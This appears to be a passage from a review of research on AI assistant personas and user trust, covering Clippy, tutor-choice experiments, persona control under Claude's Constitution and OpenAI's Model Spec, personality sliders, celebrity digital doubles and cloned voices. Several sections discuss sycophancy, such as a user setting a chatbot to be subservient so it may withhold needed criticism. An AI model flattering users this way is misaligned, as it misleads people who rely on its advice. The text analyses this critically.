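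Word already suggested its letter-writing feature in a yellow bar at the top of the screen, so the designers had expected users to accept the same suggestion from a character. The character itself may have made the suggestion more irritating. But a character that pops up is also harder to ignore than a bar, and Sinofsky gives no measurements that could separate the two effects.

*Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Swartz's undergraduate thesis at Stanford, found that appearance and behaviour both affected how people responded to assistants like Clippy, especially in combination with how the software labelled them. For example, it mattered whether the assistant appeared as a character and whether it told jokes. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz considered the unprompted offer to help with letters Clippy's main fault, but some of the users he interviewed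 found Clippy helpful or even entertaining.

*Be Quiet?*, by Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, is the best test of interruptions. They asked 49 students to edit a document with an unfamiliar program that had no menus, only key combinations. Some students had a printed manual. Others could question an on-screen talking head operated by a hidden experimenter. For one group, the head also made unrequested suggestions, such as naming the paste command just after a student had copied text. It suggested each command at most once, and only if the student had neither used that command nor asked about it.

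| | Head that made suggestions | Head that only answered | Printed manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 874 | 869 | 805 |
| Commands remembered (of 18) | 12.1 | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| "Worthwhile" (1 = strongly agree, 9 = strongly disagree) | 1.8 | 3.2 | – |
| "Intrusive" (same scale) | 6.7 | 7.1 | – |
| "Annoying" (same scale) | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |

The suggestions did not significantly improve students' speed or memory, but students did not find them annoying. Twelve of the 15 who received suggestions reacted favourably to them. Of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, four liked the idea of adding suggestions. All of these students knew Clippy, and their comments about it were clearly negative, so Xiao and colleagues suspected that bad experiences had put them off the idea.

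This is good evidence that people can welcome an interruption if it is useful and well timed. It does not show that Clippy's looks were harmless, because both versions of the head looked the same. Four students said they preferred the Office Assistant's cat or dog, so changing the character seems to have made it more likeable to some people, but four comments are very weak evidence. Users could also turn the Assistant off, which was a more effective remedy than choosing another character. Microsoft (2001) turned it off by default in Office XP.

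### Learners who chose their tutor

People might still benefit from choosing a character if the choice itself gives them a sense of control. Ozogul, Johnson and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Investigating the impact of pedagogical agent gender matching and learner choice*, with 334 middle school pupils learning about electrical circuits. The program offered four tutors: a boy, a girl, a man and a woman. They all taught the same lesson, and the adults had the same voices as the children. About half of the pupils chose a tutor from still pictures, and the program assigned one at random to the rest.

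Pupils mostly chose a tutor like themselves. Of those given a choice, 85% picked a young tutor and 89% picked one of their own sex. Having a choice did not change their ratings of the program or their total test scores. But Ozogul and colleagues reported that it raised scores from 1.34 to 1.70 out of 3 on "far transfer" problems, which were less similar to those in the lesson.

That benefit probably comes from how the researchers calculated the averages. They gave equal weight to every combination of tutor and pupil, so the three pupils who chose an adult tutor of the opposite sex, and who happened to do very well, counted as much as the 128 who chose a young tutor of their own sex. If every pupil counts equally, the averages are 1.30 with a choice and 1.34 without one. This comparison is the better test of whether offering a choice helped, because the researchers randomly decided who received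 one.

The experiment also shows how letting pupils choose their tutor can mislead researchers. Among pupils who chose, those with an adult tutor did better on the far transfer problems than those with a young one. This may have been due to the pupils rather than the tutors, because those who chose an adult were slightly older and had scored higher on the pretest (4.08 against 3.08). When the program assigned the tutors, the tutor's age made no significant difference to far transfer scores.

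Other experiments also give little support to the idea that choice improves learning:

| Experiment | Learners | Learning | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno and Flowerday (2006), in *Students’ Choice of Animated Pedagogical Agents in Science Learning* | College students | Students who had a choice learned less from a tutor of their own ethnicity than from one of another | They also rated the program lower with a tutor of their own ethnicity |
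| Kim and Wei (2011), in *The impact of learner attributes and learner choice in an agent-based environment* | 210 high school students | Choice had no effect | Boys were more positive if they chose, and girls if the program assigned a tutor |
| *Choosing Your Digital Teacher* (2025) | 87 university students | Choice had no significant effect | No significant effect on motivation or sense of autonomy |

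The students in Moreno and Flowerday's experiment may have concentrated on a tutor they identified with rather than on the lesson. But students who chose a tutor of their own ethnicity may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The 2025 experiment used much more realistic tutors than the earlier experiments did, so crude animation is unlikely to be the only reason that choosing a tutor has so little effect. With about 29 students in each group, the 2025 experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

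These experiments were about learning and attitudes, not trust. In the LEGO experiment described earlier, participants most wanted to work again with the virtual instructor they had customised, which suggests that people can become attached to a character they have shaped. Picking one of four pictures may be too small a choice to create that attachment.

### Who can change an assistant's persona

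A language-model assistant offers far more choice than a gallery of pictures, and several parties share control of it.

| Who | What they can change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and default character | Its own policies and the law |
| Operator | The persona, the instructions and how much users can adjust | The developer's policies and the law |
| User | A preset personality, a voice or written instructions, where the product offers them | Whatever the operator and developer allow |

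Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave. An operator can give Claude a persona, change or restrict its default behaviour, and decide how much of that behaviour users can change. Claude is supposed to follow even an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, unless the potential for harm is too great. It is also supposed to assume that users may not be able to see the operator's instructions. A user who finds an assistant unusually warm may therefore be unable to tell whether its developer or its operator made it so.

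Operators cannot override everything about Claude's behavior. Claude can play an AI character with a different name, but it is not supposed to deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". This standard differs from calibration, because someone could sincerely endorse relying on an assistant without knowing how often it is wrong.

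OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which covers default behaviour including honesty, personality and style (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). It gives OpenAI's instructions priority over developers', and developers' priority over users'. According to OpenAI, developers and users can override most of the guidelines, but only within boundaries the company sets. Documents like these state what a company intends, but a model may not always comply, so Guo and Wolfe introduced tests to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec.

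Users' options range from simple presets to detailed descriptions. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues note in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) that ChatGPT gained selectable personalities with the release of GPT-5. They also describe ChatLab, a research system in which people choose an avatar and a voice for an emotional support chatbot and describe what they want in their own words. On Character.ai, a commercial platform, people can talk to imitations of fictional characters and real people such as William Shakespeare.

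Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The same article also requires operators to disclose deepfakes, which could include a realistic double of a celebrity or a copy of someone's voice.

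A notice that an assistant is an AI can correct the mistaken belief that it is human. It probably does much less to prevent other kinds of misplaced trust. In the sycophancy research, for example, labelling an adviser as an AI did not significantly weaken the effect of its approval. The notice also does not reveal who chose the persona or how often the assistant is wrong.

### A chatbot with personality sliders

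Jayasiriwardene and colleagues studied what people do when they can adjust a chatbot's personality during a conversation. Sixty people discussed three imagined problems with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1: stress before a deadline, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team project with an unproductive member. The chatbot had eight sliders for qualities such as decency, vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Participants set all eight before each conversation and could then move one after each chatbot reply.

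Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in automated agents in general at 3.57 on average. Afterwards, they rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85. The increase of 0.28 points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40).

This is weak evidence that being able to adjust the personality increased trust. People may trust a particular chatbot that has just helped them more than they trust automated agents in general, whether or not it has sliders. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no group that used the same chatbot with a fixed personality. Fifteen participants also reported that moving the sliders made little difference. A stronger test would add a group without sliders and give each person in it the settings that someone in the first group had chosen. Any difference in trust would then come from being able to adjust the personality,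 not from the resulting personality.

The trust scores also can't show whether the trust was deserved, because the researchers did not measure the quality of the chatbot's advice. Participants' choices give some reason to worry that it wasn't. They generally wanted the chatbot to be decent, engaging and ready to serve, and subservience was one of the qualities they adjusted most. One participant favoured vibrancy, decency and subservience partly because the chatbot's harsh manner was affecting "how I see my team and my ability to lead". That person may have been right to want a more polite chatbot, but a more subservient one may also leave out criticism that a new team leader needs to hear. If so, the user would have asked for sycophancy, perhaps without realising how it would affect the advice.

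### Celebrities in customer service

Operators can choose personas that most users could not create for themselves. For *Celebrity at Your Service*, researchers used AI to create a digital double of the actor Hugh Jackman as a customer service agent. People who saw an agent as more of a celebrity also thought it more able, benevolent and honest, which made them trust it more and want to use the service. People also forgave mistakes more readily when a celebrity agent made them.

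Yuan and colleagues confirmed in two experiments that people found a digital agent more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it resembled a celebrity, and engaged with it more. They also reacted less harshly to its errors. These effects appeared whether an AI or a human controlled the agent, so a notice that the customer is dealing with AI might not remove them.

The two kinds of agent had the same underlying performance, so people trusted at least one of them too much or too little. The results do not show which, because they cover impressions, engagement and reactions to mistakes, not whether people accepted wrong answers.

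Yuan and colleagues present the effect as a possible remedy for "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Like trust resilience, the effect helps customers only if the agent is still reliable.

Other identities may affect trust differently. *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase* (Qi, Wang and Tang, 2026) compared digital doubles of celebrities and experts with realistic digital humans. Celebrities' doubles made product recommendations more effective mainly through emotional trust, while experts' doubles also worked through cognitive trust, which is based on believing someone is competent. A patient who sees a well-known doctor's face on a medical chatbot may therefore wrongly assume that the chatbot has the doctor's knowledge.

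Faces that aren't famous can also influence people. In *Brains or Beauty*, people searched for answers with the help of virtual agents that differed in reliability and attractiveness. Attractiveness mattered more than reliability for how much people said they trusted an agent and how accurate they thought it was. In their behaviour, people showed trust in reliable agents only when those agents were also attractive. They may therefore have trusted unattractive but reliable agents too little.

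### The cloned voice of someone you know

An operator can also copy only a person's voice. Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice*, ran two small studies at Augsburg University. In the first, 17 students rated their lecturer from memory, then watched short videos of a virtual character speaking once with a copy of the lecturer's voice and once with a copy of a stranger's. In the second, 65 people who followed one of two online content creators did the same for that creator.

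The researchers measured how far each person's rating of the character was from their rating of the real speaker. This distance should shrink if a familiar voice transfers someone's impression of its owner to the character. In the first study, it shrank for likability and agreeableness, but not for competence or the other personality traits. In the second, which they had preregistered, it shrank only for extraversion. They measured trust only in the second study and found no significant effect.

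The result for extraversion may also be a false positive. The second study tested eight outcomes, and even if the voice affected none of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 34%, assuming the tests were independent.

Even a clear result might not have meant greater trust. Suppose someone rates their trust in a content creator at 6 out of 7, and their trust in the character at 4 with a stranger's voice and 5 with the creator's. The distance between the creator's and character's ratings shrinks from 2 to 1, and trust in the character rises. But if someone rates the creator only 2, and the creator's voice lowers the character's rating from 4 to 3, the distance still shrinks from 2 to 1 while trust in the character falls.

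Many participants recognised the creator's voice, and some said it did not suit the character's appearance. Others found the face stiff or the speech artificial with either voice. The comments about the mismatch fit the earlier experiment, in which people trusted an interviewer less when its face and voice did not match. A celebrity's double avoids this problem because its appearance and voice belong to the same person.

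Kuch and colleagues' findings are mildly reassuring about operators who give a new character a familiar voice. But they provide no evidence about fraudsters who use a cloned voice to impersonate a relative by phone, because the character in the study never claimed to be the person whose voice it used.

### Applying the older evidence to adjustable assistants

Most of the older experiments assigned characters at random, so people who met a friendly character resembled those who met a businesslike one. When users choose, the two groups may differ from the start, as the pupils who chose different tutors did. If a company finds that people who use its warmest preset trust the assistant most, the preset may have increased their trust, or trusting people may have chosen it.

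Self-selection also makes it harder to predict how many people a persona will mislead. Suppose a warm persona causes half of all users to accept ten more wrong answers in every hundred and has no effect on the other half. A randomised experiment would find an average increase of five. If users chose their own persona, the increase among those who chose the warm one could range from zero, if only the unaffected half chose it, to ten, if only the susceptible half did. The tutor experiments tested self-selection for learning, and the slider experiment recorded which personalities people preferred. Neither tested whether a warm persona is most likely to mislead the people who choose it.

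The people who choose a persona may also have different interests. Laura's designers wanted people to exercise more, whereas an operator may earn more when customers trust a recommendation, whether or not it is good. Yuan and colleagues write that digital doubles of celebrities offer businesses value comparable to traditional celebrity endorsements. Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, a page about the same line of research, identifies manipulation of users as a risk. The experiments show that a persona can increase trust, but they did not test how operators choose personas or whether customers end up worse off. Operators also have some reason to be careful, since customers who follow bad advice may not come back.

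Experiments offer better evidence than real products that an agent's persona can be separated from its performance. The celebrity experiments changed an agent's identity without changing its performance, and the trivia experiment described earlier rewrote a chatbot's answers in a warmer style. Among real products, Microsoft promoted its chatbot Xiaoice as a "sympathetic ear" and a later one, Tay, as "AI with zero chill". According to *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), the two used the same techniques, but Xiaoice gained millions of monthly users, while Tay attracted trolls and Microsoft withdrew it. But they served different countries, so their personas may not explain the difference.

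In real products, telling a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. A developer can also replace the model but keep the assistant's name, voice and manner. In the research on a travel information system, people could keep following advice after it had become less accurate. None of the persona experiments described here tested whether a familiar character makes a drop in accuracy harder to notice.
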